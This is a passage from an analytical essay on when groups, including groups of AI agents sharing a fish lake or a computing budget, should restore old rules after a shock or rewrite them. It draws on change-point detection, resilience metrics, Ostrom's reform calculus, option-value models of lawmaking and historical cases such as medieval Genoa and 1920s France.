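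where $x_n$ is the latest reading, and the alarm goes off when $W_n$ reaches a chosen threshold. If the agents use the same 40% and 80% for a healthy lake and a damaged one, a poor count adds 1 and a good count subtracts about 1.6. With a threshold of 2, two poor counts in a row are enough, but a healthy lake produces such a pair 16% of the time. A threshold of 5 needs at least five poor counts. Five in a row are rare in a healthy lake, at about 1%, but in a damaged one the fish would be gone before the alarm sounded.

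*Ultimate limits for quickest quantum change-point detection* (2022) illustrates the same trade-off with a coin whose chance of heads rises from one in five to one in four. A higher threshold for declaring a change makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the average wait for a false alarm grows exponentially. In the coin example, raising the threshold from 6 to 22 makes detection about four times slower and false alarms millions of times rarer.

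So a high threshold adds little delay where readings come quickly. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) points out that a delay of 60 readings means two months if they arrive daily and one second if they arrive 60 times a second. A scheduler may log thousands of jobs an hour, but the lake gives one count per round. A better formula would not help much, because the cumulative-sum alarm already achieves essentially the shortest worst-case delay when false alarms must be very rare, a result that *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) attributes to the mathematician Gary Lorden. To detect a change sooner, a group at a lake has to find more informative readings or accept more false alarms.

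The institution can accept them more easily if different thresholds lead to different actions. Crossing a low threshold could start a temporary limit and a test, while crossing a much higher one could put a rewrite on the agenda.

A group can correctly detect a change and still need to find out whether it will last. *Quickest Search for a Change Point* (2018) explains that the classical theory assumes a change is permanent once it has happened. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (2019) covers the related problem of detecting a change that matters while ignoring one that doesn't. For a computing budget, the change to ignore might be the end-of-quarter rush. *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics* (Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli, 2017) studies changes that pass through temporary phases before they settle. Rehm's lake can behave like this, with its capacity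 falling through 85 and 70 on the way to 56. A group that rewrote its quota for a capacity of 85 would soon have to rewrite it again.

### Whether agents notice

An alarm is useful partly because agents don't reliably notice changes on their own. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had eight models work out a hidden rule that determined the best of four actions in settings such as finance and cybersecurity. The agents could test cases of their own design at any time. Partway through, the rule changed without warning: one factor stopped mattering, another began to matter, and a third began to have the opposite effect.

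Six of the models had performed clearly better than chance before the change. Their accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 percentage points in the first batch after it, and at the end was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level. In 36.3% of the episodes that Wang and colleagues could compare, the agent described the rule identically before and after the change. The models were also better at spotting a new factor than the reversal of an old one. Missing a reversal is a worry for institutions because a familiar rule can start to have the opposite effect, as when a cap that once protected the budget might now leave half of it unspent.

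Agents that retested their earlier cases were better at identifying the change. When Wang and colleagues required a minimum number of tests, the average rose from about 34 to 54 per episode, but accuracy fell slightly. This fits the lake example, where ten rounds at a catch of 30 would be less informative than one round at 20. An institution could keep a fixed set of old cases and rerun them on a schedule, so that it checks for a change even when nobody suspects one.

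An agent that notices a change must also work out its cause, and Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *When Successful Strategies Fail* that some models do this much less reliably than others. They took computing tasks that agents could already solve and altered something the usual solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. On the main set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models dropped from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each noticed a change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 55.3%. The weaker models more often repeated what had just failed.

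When Singh and colleagues told the agents what had changed, but not how to respond, the models recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average. An operator who cuts a budget or swaps a model should therefore tell the agents. Operators may well fail to do this because they don't think of a changed setting as a shock.

When nobody outside the group knows what changed, an explicit check can help. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent with a check that fires when recent observations contradict its account of what causes what. Across five datasets, the agent never adapted to a switched rule unless the check had fired first, partly because the check also gives the agent its instructions for exploring again. In the four cases where the check detected the change but the agent still failed, the agent misidentified the new rule or ran out of steps.

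### When a passing shock does lasting damage

A shock can pass and still leave the system unable to recover. In a lake with a capacity of 100 and a catch of 35, the fish stock recovers from any level above 70 and falls to zero from any level below it, so 70 is a tipping point. If pollution pushes the stock below 70, fishing at the old quota will empty the lake even if the pollution clears within a day.

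The ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished two meanings of resilience. Engineering resilience is the speed at which a system returns to its usual state after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance it can absorb before it moves into a different state and stays there. Brian Walker, Holling and colleagues later used "latitude" for the furthest a system can be pushed before it loses the ability to recover. Anderies and colleagues likewise treat robustness as staying within the range of conditions from which a system returns.

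The lake's tipping point is always twice the total catch. A full lake can lose up to 30 fish and recover when the catch is 35, and up to 44 when the catch is 28. At the limit of 10 fish each, or 50 in all, it can't lose any. A full lake can sustain that limit forever in ordinary years, but if a single fish dies unexpectedly, the stock starts to fall and keeps falling as long as the limit stays in place.

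Recovery also slows near the edge. At a catch of 35, the lake refills from 90 in one round, from 80 in two and from 72 in four. If a resource takes longer and longer to recover from shocks of the same size, its margin is probably shrinking, even if it has recovered every time.

Some losses are permanent whatever the rule. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) uses an orchard game in which apples grow back faster when more are left on the tree, but a tree that loses its last apple disappears. Habits may behave similarly. An official of one of Taiwan's irrigation associations complained that fewer and fewer farmers understood their own systems or knew how to organise one another. If that is true, bringing back the fees would not by itself bring back the maintenance. The group therefore has to ask both whether the cause of the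 trouble is still present and whether the system would recover without it. If the cause has gone but the stock is below the tipping point, the group should adopt a temporary measure first and then restore the old rules.

### Measuring recovery

Once a group has responded, it needs some way to tell how well it is recovering. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, propose a score that compares a disturbed run with an undisturbed one. For each measure of the group's welfare, such as the number of apples, let P be its value in the disturbed run and R its value in the reference run. The shock comes at time $t_i$, the worst point at $t_f$ and the end of the recovery period at $t_r$. The score is

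$$J = \frac{t_i + F\,(t_f - t_i) + G\,(t_r - t_f)}{t_r}, \qquad F = \frac{\int_{t_i}^{t_f} P\,dt}{\int_{t_i}^{t_f} R\,dt}, \qquad G = \frac{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} P\,dt}{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} R\,dt}.$$

F shows how much of the normal level the group kept while things were getting worse, and G how much it had during recovery. A score of 1 means that the shock made no difference overall, and a score above 1 means that the group did better than without it. Time before the shock counts in full, so a late shock produces a higher score than an early one of the same severity. (The 2025 study prints a slightly different formula, which would not generally give 1 for an undisturbed run.)

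For that study, the researchers put groups of people and groups of agents built on GPT-4 in the orchard with a bot that picked apples without restraint. They tested nine scenarios, with one, two or three shocks that each removed individual apples with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%. They combined apples left, trees left, equality, and how long players went between apples into one score. The human groups scored high in all nine scenarios, whether or not they could talk to each other. The agents' scores fell sharply as the shocks got worse. Agents that could exchange messages did much better, but they still did badly when shocks were both frequent and severe.

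The difference seems to come from the last apples, which people tended to leave and agents tended to take. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also ran a game four times as long, with slower regrowth, but only with people, because the agents had always taken every apple before the short version ended. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to how agents would compare with people now, though the scoring method is less dated.

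The score is biased in a way that matters when choosing between restoring rules and rewriting them. Suppose a game at the lake lasts 12 rounds, the shock comes after the fourth, and the score measures only the number of fish. If the capacity is still 100 and the group catches 20 fish for one round before returning to 35, the stock recovers to 100 and the score is about 0.89. If the capacity has fallen to 56 and the group switches at once to a catch of 28, the stock stays at 56, the most the lake can now hold, but the score is about 0.71. No rule could have raised it, because the score compares the stock with the lake as it was before the shock.

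A score measured against the undisturbed past therefore favours restoration. It rises as the old measures return to their old levels, so even the best adjustment to a smaller lake counts as a partial failure. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues note that the reference need not be an ideal. Once the group has good evidence that a change will last, it can compute a new reference for the new conditions. The catch of 28 scores 1 when measured against an undisturbed lake with a capacity of 56.

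The choice of reference will matter more if developers train agents on such scores. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) ranked runs of a similar orchard game by their resilience and used the ranking to derive rewards for the agents. Agents trained on a mixture of these rewards and ordinary individual ones exhausted the orchard less often. But agents trained this way could also learn to prefer whatever restores the old numbers, and that preference would then influence how they vote on changing the rules.

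## Weighing restoration against a new rule

After estimating how likely a change is to last, a group still has to decide whether the benefits of new rules would outweigh the drawbacks. Each member judges this from its own position, and members with enough votes to change the rules may gain from doing so even if everyone else ends up worse off.

### Ostrom's calculation

Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, sets out the decision member by member. Each member *i* estimates BN, the benefit it expects under the new rules, and BO, the benefit it expects if the old rules continue. The difference is its incentive to change:

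$$D_i = BN_i - BO_i.$$

If D is negative for every member, nobody has a reason to change anything. A member whose D is positive must still set it against three costs:

- C1, the time and effort of devising new rules and agreeing on them
- C2, the short-term cost of switching to new ways of using the resource
- C3, the long-term cost of monitoring the new arrangement and keeping it going

The voting rule determines how many members must come out ahead. A change is feasible only if there is at least one minimum coalition K in which every member *k* satisfies

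$$D_k > C1_k + C2_k + C3_k.$$

The group of ten agents needs seven votes to change its shares, so at least seven agents must each expect to gain more from the change than they lose. If only six do, the old shares stay, however much those six would have gained.

After a shock, BO has to mean the benefit of the old rules under future conditions. At Rehm's lake, the old limit of 7 fish each can last for the rest of the game if the capacity returns to 100 and the stock recovers, but for only two more rounds if the capacity stays at 56. So two agents can disagree about a proposal that would affect them identically if only one expects the lake to recover.

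The formula subtracts nothing for keeping the old rules, which is reasonable while the group still follows them. After months under an emergency limit, the group may have stopped. Members may have made plans around the emergency shares, and perhaps nobody checks the old shares any more. The formula should then subtract from BO the effort and disruption of reviving the old habits.

For AI agents, C1 is often tiny, but the other two costs don't shrink as much. An agent whose share falls may have to abandon a half-finished job, and someone still has to check whether the new rule works. When C1 is close to zero, a proposal that benefits a coalition only slightly can still be feasible.

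Timing also affects D. Ostrom expects users to organise only after they have noticed substantial scarcity. A limit gains them little while fish are plentiful or when there are few left to save. She warns that a fast shock may not leave them enough time to organise between those two points.

### Feasible changes that do harm

The table shows three imaginary proposals to the ten agents. Gains and losses are in hours of computing time, after subtracting each member's costs.

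| Proposal | Effect on members | Effect on outsiders | Total | Gets seven votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move time from three agents to the other seven | Seven gain 2 each, three lose 6 each | None | −4 | Yes |
| Replace a scheduler that favours four agents | Six gain 10 each, four lose 1 each | None | +56 | No |
| Run jobs on another team's computers at night | Ten gain 2 each | The other team loses 50 | −30 | Yes |

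Ostrom allows for all of these problems. A winning coalition can impose losses on the rest, a small elite can block a change that would benefit the group overall, and a group's decisions can harm people who have no vote in it. The blocked scheduler is the easiest case to fix. If the six winners gave each of the four losers 2 hours, all ten agents would gain and the proposal would pass. Compensation wouldn't work for the first proposal, because the seven winners gain less in total than the three losers lose. A stricter voting rule would stop that proposal. But even requiring all ten to agree would not protect the other team, which needs a representative or an outside authority with the power to refuse.

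Having to enforce its own rules can restrain a coalition. If the seven had to police the three themselves, and this took each of the seven more than 2 hours, they would lose more time than they gained by taking the three's time. Ostrom argues that winners who must enforce the rules themselves have a reason to choose rules that benefit the losers too, since those rules are easier to enforce. When an outside authority does the enforcing, she expects rules to favour the winners more. A scheduler that automatically applies whatever rule the agents adopt has the same effect. By sparing the majority the work of enforcement, its designer has removed one of the majority's reasons to be fair.

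### What a group loses when it changes its rules

A stable constitution helps the members of a group plan, because they know what the others will probably do. Khan and Stinchcombe (2015), in *The Virtues of Hesitation*, regard this coordination of actions and expectations as a constitution's basic value. Other arrangements grow up around the constitution, so changing it disrupts those as well. For example, an agent might run its long jobs at night because the others have always run theirs in the morning, although no rule requires either.

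*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of social norms among language-model agents, observes that unwritten norms cover more situations than explicit rules but are less precise. It adds that current methods don't measure the expectations behind the agents' behaviour, so a group can repeal a written rule without knowing what else depended on it. Changing a rule may have large effects. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) compared rules of exchange in simulated markets with the same agents and payoffs, and found that the rules alone changed the results about as much as large differences between model families did. An operator who would test a new model before installing it therefore has as much reason to test a new rule.

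Members also make commitments they can't take back. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk, so a government that wants more of it needs stable and credible policies. At the lake, an agent invests by saving a fish instead of eating it. A law that seized the largest savings in a crisis might keep a poorer member alive, but each agent would then have less reason to save for the next crisis. A treasury that the agents had agreed on in advance would not have this drawback, because each would have known what it might have to give up.

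A change may also lead to more changes. *Resetting The Clock* (1993) followed 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years and found that a newspaper's risk of failing rose immediately after it made an organisational change, and that such changes made further changes more likely for a time. Newspapers that change may already be in difficulty, so the change itself may not have caused the failures. Research on other organisations has had mixed results. In the personnel rules of a German bank, for instance, earlier changes made further ones less likely. Operators can check the record of amendments to see whether their groups of agents get into the habit of rewriting rules.

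### The value of waiting

In *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001) compare passing a law to making an investment. Lawmakers don't know how much good a law will do, they can't recover what they put into it if it turns out badly, and they can usually postpone it. So it may be better to delay even a law that is worth passing.

Suppose that ten rounds remain. Compared with the old rules, a rewrite gains the group 6 a round if the change is lasting and loses it 4 a round if the change is passing. The rewrite itself costs 15, which stands for all of Ostrom's costs added up over the members. If the change is lasting, acting now brings 60 − 15 = 45. If it is passing, acting now brings −40 − 15 = −55. With a probability *p* that the change is lasting, the expected result is

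$$45p - 55(1-p) = 100p - 55,$$

which is positive when *p* is above 55%. At that level, acting now beats never acting.

But the group may be able to wait two rounds to learn whether the change is lasting, and rewrite only if it is. It would then gain 6 in each of the remaining eight rounds, minus 15 for the rewrite, for a total of 33. If the change is passing, the group keeps the old rules and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 33*p*, and acting now is better only when 100*p* − 55 is more than 33*p*, or when *p* is above 82%. Between 55% and 82%, rewriting now would gain something on average, but the group should still wait because waiting would gain more.

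Suppose that a lasting change also causes a loss of 60 unless the group acts at once, perhaps because part of the fish stock will die out. Waiting is then worth 33*p* − 60*p* = −27*p*, and acting now is better when *p* is above 43%.

These thresholds share a simple form. Let A be what the group loses by acting now if the change turns out to be passing, and B what it loses by holding back if the change turns out to be lasting. It should act now when

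$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

| Situation | A | B | Act now above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group must act now or never | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| Two rounds of waiting settle the question | 55 | 12 | 82% |
| The same, with a loss of 60 from delay | 55 | 72 | 43% |
| Two rounds settle it, and repeal costs 15 | 38 | 12 | 76% |
| Two rounds settle it, and repeal is free | 23 | 12 | 66% |

With the counts of young fish used earlier, it would take two poor counts in a row to pass 43%, three to pass 55%, and five to pass 82%.

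The most important assumption behind the first three rows is that the group can't undo an early rewrite, so it loses 4 a round until the end. In the last two rows, the group can repeal the new rule after two rounds. Another assumption is that those two rounds are enough to reliably tell a passing shock from a lasting one. At Rehm's lake, they would be enough only if the group first cut its catch far enough for the difference to show. Parisi and colleagues consider a related case in which lawmakers learn by putting a law into effect, which is a reason to act sooner.

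The example adds up gains and losses regardless of whom they affect, and it treats a large loss as just a multiple of a small one. Both simplifications are unsafe if a member could run out of savings and drop out for good. The example also assumes that one rewrite never leads to another. If each rewrite had a one-in-three chance of making another necessary, and the later rewrites brought no further benefit, the expected cost would rise from 15 to 22.5 and the threshold from 55% to 62.5%.

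A temporary measure often does better than waiting or rewriting. Suppose the group loses 5 by adopting the new rule for only two rounds, and a further 15 if it then decides to keep it. This is better than both waiting and an immediate rewrite between 65% and 89%. If the temporary rule also prevents the loss of 60, it is the best choice from 16% to 89%. A group facing a possible disaster therefore has a strong reason to act early, but rarely has a strong reason to make its first action permanent.

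*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) works through a similar choice for a policy to eliminate a pollutant. The policy costs $2 billion. Each ton of pollution does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years this will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Adopting the policy today is worth $0.5 billion more than never adopting it. Waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage is high is worth $87 million more than adopting it today.

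Acting now becomes better than waiting if either the damage is harder to undo or the policy is easier to undo. If the pollutant decays by 1% a year instead of 2%, acting now is better by $162 million. If the government could recover 90% of the $2 billion by abandoning the policy after ten years, acting now would be better by $98 million. The decision depends on both the cost of a mistaken policy and the permanent damage, though people who argue for waiting tend to mention only the cost, and people who argue for haste only the damage.

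A frightening forecast justifies haste only if rewriting the rules quickly would prevent enough of the harm. If the loss of 60 in the lake example would happen whether or not the group acted at once, it would be the same under every option, and the threshold would go back up to 82%.

### How long to hesitate

A group rarely knows that its doubts will end in exactly two rounds. Often the only evidence is that the new conditions have lasted another week. Khan and Stinchcombe study this case. If conditions are less likely to revert the longer they have lasted, the group should wait until the rate of reversal has fallen to

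$$h^* = \frac{g - rC}{C + L},$$

where *g* is what the right rule gains over the wrong one each round, C is the cost of changing the rules and *r* is the rate at which the group discounts the future. L is how much worse off the group would be with the new rule than with the old one if conditions reverted. When changing back also costs C, L can't be more than C, because the group could always pay to change back.

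With a gain of 6, a cost of 15 and almost no discounting, *h*\* is between 0.2 and 0.4 reversals a round. If the cost doubles to 30, these figures halve, so the group has to wait until a reversal is much less likely. A higher cost of passing or repealing a rule justifies a longer delay. If the rate of reversal never changes, the group learns nothing by watching and should either switch immediately or not at all.

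Khan and Stinchcombe apply this to two amendments to the American constitution. The 1919 ban on alcohol lasted 14 years. The 1920 amendment giving women the vote came 72 years after the convention usually taken as the start of the campaign. They suggest that Prohibition seemed to have few drawbacks, since a new income tax could replace the revenue from alcohol and supporters expected the public to embrace temperance once it was law. Taking the vote away from people who have it is very hard, which may explain part of the hesitation over women's suffrage. But a delay that is best for those who control the amendment procedure can be bad for everyone else, and most of the women harmed by this one had no say in how long it lasted.

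The reasoning changes when a crisis, such as an approaching hurricane, becomes more likely each day. Delay still postpones the expense of a precaution, but the growing danger eventually outweighs that saving. People's expectations also favour acting earlier. Fagan and Khan write in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* that people prepare for a preventive measure if they expect it to arrive in time. Residents might repair houses behind a planned sea wall, for example, but move away if they expect the wall to come too late.

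The model assumes that lawmakers and citizens want the same result, which is only partly true of agents that share a lake. If the agents knew that a lower limit was coming, they would rush to take more before it applied, just as people rush to spend before a spending freeze. A cut in the use of a shared resource should therefore take effect as soon as it passes.

### Rules made for other conditions

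In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) tested what happens when agents keep following rules designed for different conditions. They placed six agents, all built on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, in three environments. In a gridworld, two teams of three gathered materials for building projects and could attack or rob each other. In a trading game, the agents exchanged goods to meet private goals. In a public-goods game, each agent received 10 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a shared pool, which the program multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. In all three environments, an overseer removed the lowest performer every ten rounds.

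The public-goods game sets each agent's interest against the group's. If all six agents contribute their 10 tokens, each gets back 15. If one keeps its 10 while the others contribute, it ends the round with 22.5 and the others end with 12.5 each.

Some groups had no rules. Others started with none and could amend them every ten rounds, when each agent could propose up to two changes and a majority decided. The remaining groups had to follow fixed rules that an automated search had optimised beforehand. Niranjani and colleagues ran each arrangement ten times in each environment, for 90 runs. They then ran another 90 of the public-goods game with multipliers of 1.5, 1 and 0.75, keeping the rules optimised for 1.5. The score was

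$$S = 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C,$$

where P is productivity, V is the share of agents that survived and C is conflict. Because of the overseer, no group could score much above 0.6.

| Environment | No rules | Rules the agents voted | Optimised rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
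| Public goods, multiplier 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The differences in trading are small enough to be due to chance, as is the gridworld difference between voted rules and no rules. In the public-goods game, the optimised rules required every agent to contribute all 10 tokens, announce that it would, and spend a token to punish anyone who gave less. These rules did best at a multiplier of 1.5. At 0.75, each contributed token loses a quarter of its value, so agents that all contribute everything get back 7.5 tokens each instead of keeping 10. The optimised rules then came last, behind having no rules, so repealing them without a replacement would have helped.

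Their score hardly changes between the rows because the study measures wealth against what full contribution would earn at the current multiplier. Agents that contribute everything score about 0.475 at any multiplier, even though they earn half as much at 0.75 as at 1.5. The scores are therefore useful only for comparing arrangements within a row.

A conditional rule would have avoided the problem: "Contribute everything if the multiplier is above 1, and nothing if it is below 1." By the study's formula, agents that obeyed it would score about 0.475 at a multiplier of 1.5 and 0.6 at a multiplier of 0.75, at least as well as any arrangement in the experiment. The search ran only at a multiplier of 1.5, so nothing in it favored such a rule.

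None of the 30 groups that voted on their own rules in the first set of runs proposed that members pay to punish each other. Of these groups, 29 adopted some other penalty, such as a smaller share, and expected the system to apply it, but nothing in the simulation did. Niranjani and colleagues think self-governing groups are reluctant to vote for sanctions against their own members, and that this explains much of the gap in performance. The agents may also have assumed that someone else would enforce the rules.

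The results leave the role of punishment unclear. The study lists conflict as zero in every public-goods run, which would mean that no agent ever paid to punish another, even under the rule that required it. But with a multiplier of 1, contributions only move tokens around, so every group should end up equally rich. The groups without rules were about 13% poorer than those with optimised rules, and their scores were slightly lower than their wealth and survival alone would produce. Unrecorded punishment would explain both. If so, agents without rules were already punishing each other, and the optimised rules helped partly by giving agents less reason to punish.

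The experiment has other limits. It used a single model, and the researchers switched off the debate stage, so the agents voted on proposals without discussing them. They also didn't run the search again after changing the multiplier. The results therefore show only that rules made for the current conditions can beat rules made for the old ones, not that voting works better than optimisation in new conditions. Each group also played at one multiplier throughout, so none had to give up familiar rules or deal with the difficulties of switching. The experiment thus measures the benefit of a better-fitting rule but leaves out most of the case for restoration. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with optimised rules and letting the agents amend them, but they did not test this.

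### Conditions that favour each response

The conditions in the table can conflict. For example, if a change is probably short-lived but delay might be disastrous, the group should adopt a temporary measure while it looks for better evidence.

| | Restoration | Conditional rule | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the old rule failed | Members broke it, or the shock has passed | It suits some recurring conditions but not others | The conditions it was made for are unlikely to return |
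| Evidence about the change | The resource is back above its tipping point | The group can measure the condition cheaply, and no interested member controls the reading | The probability that the change is lasting exceeds the threshold for acting |
| Cost of delay | Small | Small, because the rule adjusts without a vote | Large, and a temporary measure would not prevent it |
| Undoing a mistaken rewrite | Expensive or impossible | Unnecessary, because the adjustment ends with the condition | Cheap |
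| Commitments under the old rule | Many and long | Members can plan for either condition | Few, or the winners can compensate those who made them |
| Who would gain from new rules | Mainly the coalition that proposes them | Most members over a full cycle of good and bad periods | Most members, without serious harm to outsiders |

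## What human institutions show about reform after crises

Human groups seldom choose between restoring and rewriting their rules through calm calculations like those above. They argue over who should bear the losses, put off the decision, and then change a lot at once. Scholars disagree about what the crisis itself contributes to the change. A rule that worked until the crisis broke it may work again afterwards, but restoring a rule that was already failing will probably lead to another crisis.

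### Three accounts of institutional change

In one account, institutions stay much the same for long periods and change during short ones called critical junctures. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. At other times, the interests and habits that have formed around the existing rules leave people little choice.

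One example is Germany in January 1933. The historian Henry Turner argues that a return to full democracy was no longer possible that month, but that a military regime still was. Instead, the decisions of about a dozen people led to Hitler's appointment as chancellor on 30 January, which shaped the next twelve years.

Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a crisis makes change possible, but the people in a position to decide choose whether to change the institution or restore it. They count a crisis as a critical juncture even if the old institution is restored, and they criticise scholars who study only the crises that ended in change. Without the other crises for comparison, it is hard to tell which decisions led to change. An operator who keeps records only of crises that led to rewrites will have the same difficulty.

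A critical juncture can occur without a crisis. A low-level German customs official suggested Article 177 of the 1958 Treaty of Rome, which allowed national courts to refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. The resulting cases helped turn a set of treaties into something close to a constitution, which the signatory governments had not foreseen. When a group rewrites its rules in a hurry, a clause that nobody debated may have the largest long-term effect.

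In a second account, most change is gradual. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, distinguish four kinds of gradual change. Which kind is likely depends on whether defenders of the old rules can block changes and on how much room the rules leave for interpretation.

| Kind of change | What happens | Example | Can defenders block changes? | Room for interpretation |
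|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Market institutions in China compete with state control | No | Little |
| Layering | People add new rules beside the old ones | European conservatives add voluntary pensions to public ones | Yes | Little |
| Drift | The rules stay the same, but their effect changes with conditions | Japanese electoral districts stay the same while people move to the cities | Yes | Much |
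| Conversion | People put the old rules to a new use | The YMCA turns from a religious mission into a community organisation | No | Much |

Drift is the easiest to miss. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party stayed in power partly by neglecting to move parliamentary seats to the growing cities, so the effect of the electoral rules changed while the rules stayed the same. The ten agents' budget could drift in the same way. If the company moves five of them to a model that uses three times as much computing time per job, every agent still gets a tenth of the budget, but those five can finish only a third as many jobs as before. On this account, an institution can change without a crisis, and when one comes, the written rules may be a poor guide to what there is to restore.

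Greif and Laitin (2004) give the third account in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*. They argue that an institution slowly alters some of the conditions that support it, such as its members' wealth or loyalties. The institution reinforces itself if these changes allow it to survive in a wider range of circumstances, and undermines itself if they narrow that range. Members of an institution that is undermining itself may behave as before until a shock arrives.

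Their example is medieval Genoa, where rival clans governed together from about 1096. Each clan kept the peace because it feared the others' soldiers, and their cooperation made the city rich. But the richer Genoa became, the more a clan stood to gain by seizing it. The clans fortified their quarters, recruited followers and taught their members to avenge insults. From 1154 a threat from the emperor Frederick Barbarossa held them together. When civil wars in Germany distracted him in 1164, Genoa fell into a long civil war, even though the clans had kept the peace without such a threat before 1154.

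In 1194 the clans agreed to hire an outsider, the *podestà*, to govern for a year with his own soldiers and judges. They paid him at the end of his term. A clan that seized the city would have had no reason to pay him, so he had good reason to stop any clan from trying. This restored order for a time, but the clans kept arming and the new system eventually collapsed too. Venice had similar rivalries, but it shared its offices among all the important clans and chose its head of state by an elaborate mix of lots and voting, which gave a clan little reason to arm.

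Greif and Laitin think institutional change is often slow but looks sudden because a crisis reveals that the old behaviour is no longer sustainable. Genoa also shows that rewriting the rules can stop fighting without removing its cause.

The operator of an AI-run institution may be able to test, in a way that historians can't, whether a crisis came from a problem that built up inside the institution or from a new kind of shock. It could copy the institution as it is now and expose the copy to a shock that the institution survived a year ago. If the same models fail under the same rules, something that has built up since then, such as hoarded credit, has probably undermined the rules. If they cope, the new shock is the more likely explanation.

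### Why groups delay reform

People may keep a rule long after they all agree that it has failed. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explain such delays as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. In their model, a government has a large budget deficit that can only be closed with higher taxes, and each group tries to shift the burden to the others. The deficit continues until one group concedes and accepts a disproportionate share. Waiting is rational for each group, even though all of them would have lost less by reaching the same settlement at the start.

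In France after the First World War, for example, the left wanted to tax wealth, the right preferred to tax consumption, and inflation rose while they argued. In July 1926 the left's coalition fell apart, and a new government under Raymond Poincaré stabilised the currency, partly by raising consumption taxes.

A simplified version of the model shows what the waiting costs. Suppose two teams of agents share a computing budget and must give up 100 hours between them. The team that concedes will give up 80 hours and the other 20. Each team also loses 5 hours for every day that the dispute lasts. Winning would save a team 60 hours, so it is worth waiting another day if the chance that the other team will concede that day is at least 5 in 60, or one in twelve. If each team concedes with exactly that probability, the dispute lasts about six days on average. In general, the expected delay is

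$$T = \frac{L - W}{2c},$$

where *L* is what the loser gives up, *W* is what the winner gives up and *c* is what each team loses per day.

Each team loses 30 hours by waiting six days. It then gives up an average of 50 hours in the settlement, so it loses 80 in total, the same as if it had conceded on the first day. If a deeper crisis doubled the daily loss to 10 hours, the dispute would shorten to three days, but each team would still lose 30 hours by waiting. The teams could save those hours by agreeing in advance to split any cut equally, because *L* would then equal *W* and neither would gain by holding out.

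In Alesina and Drazen's full model, no group knows exactly how much the delay hurts the others, and the group that suffers most concedes first. At Rehm's lake, that would tend to be the agent with the smallest savings. If members divide losses by waiting for someone to give in, the largest share may therefore fall on the member least able to bear it.

Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, used the model to guide a study of a large sample of countries. Governments were more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control during crises, when they were new in office, when they had large majorities, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. This supports the idea that crises speed up reform, but it does not show that the reforms were good or that faster reform justified having fewer constraints on the executive.

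### Whether crises lead to better results

The claim that reform needs a crisis is hard to refute, because its supporters can explain any failure to reform by saying the crisis was not bad enough. Easterly and Drazen, in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, made it testable by comparing how countries did after extreme trouble with how they did after moderate trouble. If crises bring useful reform, countries should do better after the extreme trouble.

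They did so on two of the measures: inflation and the black-market premium, which is how much more foreign currency costs on the illegal market than at the official rate. Easterly and Drazen found no similar evidence for budget deficits, falling income per person, or current-account deficits, which arise when a country pays more abroad than it earns there.

The economists Michael Bruno and William Easterly had already found a similar pattern in *Inflation's Children*. Among countries with foreign debt crises, those with high inflation reformed more and recovered better than those with low inflation. Countries with extremely high inflation also ended up with lower inflation than countries where it had been moderately high. The tendency of extreme figures to be followed by more ordinary ones wouldn't explain this by itself, because it would bring the worst cases down only towards the moderate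 ones. Fidrmuc and Mayes survey this research in *Crises, Reforms and Ideology* and report that the reforms that followed high inflation included privatisation and opening the economy to trade.

Foreign aid may explain part of the difference. Countries with debt crises and low inflation received more aid than those with high inflation, and donors cut aid when inflation or the black-market premium became extreme. Aid may have allowed some governments to put off reform. Inflation may also lead to reform because almost everyone notices it every day and economists broadly know how to stop it, whereas a government can borrow to cover a deficit for years.

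If the first explanation is right, an operator who adds credit whenever the agents' budget runs out will remove much of their reason to fix the shares. That doesn't mean the operator should let the crisis get worse, because an agent that runs out of savings at the lake drops out for good, while a country still exists after 1,000% inflation.

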